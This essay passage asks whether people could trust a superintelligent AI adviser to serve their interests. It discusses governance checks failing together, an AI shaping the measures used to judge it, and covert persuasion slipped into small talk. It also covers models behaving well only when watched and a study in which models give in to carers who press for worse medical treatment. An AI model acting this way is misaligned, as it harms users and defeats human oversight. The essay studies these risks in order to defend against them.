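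Bias is the item on Goldman's list most relevant to whether a superintelligence would care. He cites a 1999 study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The teacher can often find out who pays for her system and what they sell, but it is much harder to find out whether the system has picked up aims that its owners don't know about.

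Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. In 2000 only an astronomer could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to tell. If someone keeps getting such questions right in advance, novices can infer that she knows something they don't. Forecasts of regret can be checked in the same way, because after three years the teacher will know whether she regrets the vineyard. However, a good record of forecasts is evidence of competence, not of care, since a good poker player also predicts what opponents will do and uses those predictions to beat them.

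### Guardians

Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, examined the case for rule by a wise minority in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He called it guardianship, after the guardians in Plato's *Republic*. In an essay drawn from his earlier book on nuclear weapons, Dahl wrote that guardians are supposed to know what the public good is and how to bring it about. They are also supposed to have "virtue", by which he meant the ability and the will to pursue that good. Mill's care premise is that outsiders lack this will.

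Dahl doubted that any group had the knowledge or the virtue to govern the rest. In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko (2024) says Dahl also argued that an elite which knew the moral truth would not act on it without popular control. Shaveko disagrees, and concludes that governing takes virtues and skills which some people inevitably have more of than others. That is surely true, but the rest of us would still need a way to identify those people and keep them virtuous once they are in power.

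A superintelligence might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human group could have. Rost (2026) observes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that the case against guardians would then have to rest on other grounds. Rost grants that the superintelligence tries to do the job people gave it, but still finds that the usual ways of controlling a powerful institution fail.

Rost's main finding is that checks which normally fail one at a time would fail together if the people using them couldn't judge performance. A central bank, for example, publishes minutes, its governor answers questions in the legislature, and politicians can replace the governor. If the minutes are obscure, the other two checks still work. But all three depend on legislators and their economists being able to tell whether the bank is doing well. If they couldn't tell, the minutes would be useless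 to them, they couldn't assess the governor's answers, and they wouldn't know when to dismiss anyone.

Better tools might reveal hidden reasoning, but they won't help if people couldn't follow the reasoning even when they could see all of it. Raz's test for authority seems to avoid this problem, because people can judge an authority by its results, but Rost sees two obstacles. A superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could say how things would have gone without it, and it could foresee and influence the measures people use to judge it. If the teacher's system blocked the purchase, she would never learn how the vineyard would have turned out. If it also kept her cheerful in the flat, it would have helped produce the contentment she might judge it by at fifty-three.

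Rost is writing about governing a society, and the argument is weaker for advice about one person's life. The teacher can see whether her vines froze without understanding how the system forecast the frost. Rost also considers only a single superintelligence, and accepts that several with different goals might restrain one another. But the argument shows that care would not be enough, because the teacher could not tell a caring system from an uncaring one if she had no way to check it.

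### What tests of current models show

Anthropic has claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models having aims that people did not intend, which is called misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing. If current models are safe mostly because they lack the ability to do great harm, their safety is no evidence that a superintelligence would care about people.

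Training can reduce bad behaviour that researchers know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten such problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods reduced all ten, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents had not trained for and to models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The agents could measure whether a fix had worked because public tests for these failures already existed, but no such test exists for whether an AI cares about the teacher's good.

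Training seems less dependable when it aims to shape a model's general character. Lindsey (2026), writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model that learned to be considerate in conversations about homework might not be considerate when managing a pension. Checking for bad motives is also getting harder, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. That is an advance in competence, but it hides the evidence people have been using.

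The clearest evidence that a model can identify what is good for someone and still not recommend it comes from medicine. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 cases in which a carer asks an AI for advice about a child, an elderly parent or an animal. In some versions, the carer wants a treatment that is worse for the patient. When the carer expressed no preference, all but one of the models gave appropriate advice at least 88 per cent of the time. When the carer wanted the worse treatment and kept asking for it, the models went along with it.

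Of the cases Claude Sonnet 5 first got right, it had switched to inappropriate advice in 7 per cent after one message from such a carer, 42 per cent after two, and 70 per cent after five. Some switching happens in any long conversation, so Mishra and colleagues also ran versions in which the carer asked follow-up questions without pressing for anything. Compared with those versions, a preference for the worse treatment raised switching by 10 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 still stated its medical objections while offering an unnecessary drug for a baby who was spitting up milk, so it had not simply forgotten the right answer.

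An adviser may be right to give way when an elderly woman wants a less effective treatment for herself. But in 112 of the cases, Mishra and colleagues compared the models' responses when the patient made the request and when her grown-up child did, and found no clear overall difference. The models also often didn't ask what the patient wanted. They seem to have responded to the wishes of whoever was typing. The teacher would be typing for herself, so she might hear that the vineyard was a wonderful idea. AI models wrote the carers' messages and judged nearly all the answers, but two medical trainees who reviewed 60 conversations also found more switching when the carer wanted the worse treatment.

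### Consent from people an AI can persuade

Requiring the teacher's agreement before a superintelligence acts would protect her only if she is more likely to agree to good proposals than to bad ones. A system that could predict what she would endorse could also choose the presentation that would win her over. Apart from the philosophical problem with induced endorsement, this creates a practical one, because her consent would no longer be evidence that the proposal was good for her.

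Suppose an honest friend can get the teacher to accept 80 per cent of good plans and 30 per cent of bad ones. Her agreement then multiplies the odds that a plan is good by about 2.7. If a superintelligence could get her to accept 95 per cent of good plans and 90 per cent of bad ones, her agreement would multiply the odds by less than 1.06. Like the agreement of the guru's followers, it would add almost no evidence that the plan is good.

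People already follow AI advice that does them no obvious good. In the British trial of GPT-4o, about three-quarters of those who discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, but two to three weeks later they were no happier than people who had talked about hobbies. A superintelligence would presumably be far more persuasive.

An assistant could hide some of its persuasion by slipping discouraging remarks about farming into months of small talk, and the teacher might never realise that it was trying to change her mind. A law could forbid this, and auditors who read a sample of the assistant's conversations might catch it.

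But a system could also seek her agreement by asking for it and arguing its case openly. A law against that would also forbid ordinary advice. Even if everything the system told her were true, she would not know what it had left out.

### Evidence people could collect for themselves

The most useful record would cover cases where the teacher's interests conflicted with somebody else's profit. Her system might tell her that a rival bank pays more interest, or that she doesn't need a subscription that the system's maker sells. She could look up the interest rates herself, and after a year without the subscription she would know whether she missed it. One customer would see only a few such cases, but thousands of customers could pool theirs. If 300 cases chosen at random from that pool contained no betrayal, people could be 95 per cent confident that the system betrayed its users in fewer than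 1 per cent of such cases.

The weakness of any such record is that the cases in it may differ from the ones that matter. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations where an AI could misbehave and succeed. Testing a system in those situations is too risky, so most of the evidence about how it would act in them has to come from situations where misbehaviour would fail. A cashier who never steals while the manager is watching may be honest or merely careful. Tests that the system couldn't distinguish from real life would help, though a superintelligence would be hard to fool.

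Beneficiaries can't see a trustee's motives, so the law has long forbidden trustees to profit from their position without permission. A similar rule could stop a company that sells vineyard loans from also running the teacher's adviser. That would remove the company's conflict of interest, but not any aims the system had acquired in training. Researchers would have to look for those inside the model, as Lindsey's team is trying to do, and the teacher would have to trust their findings.

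She could also keep her decisions reversible. A trial year at the vineyard would test both the vineyard and the system's advice, and a waiting period after she agreed to a plan would give her time to hear from someone who opposed it. The system's powers could lapse every six months unless she renewed them. Rost adds the condition that overriding a system must not take more ability than the people overriding it have. The teacher should be able to dismiss hers by walking into a branch and signing a form.

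Being able to leave also produces evidence, as Mill pointed out when he discussed slavery. If the teacher can dismiss her system at any time and has kept it for ten years, that is some evidence that it serves her, though less if it is very good at persuading her to stay. If it controlled her money and she couldn't dismiss it, her staying a customer would be no evidence that it served her.
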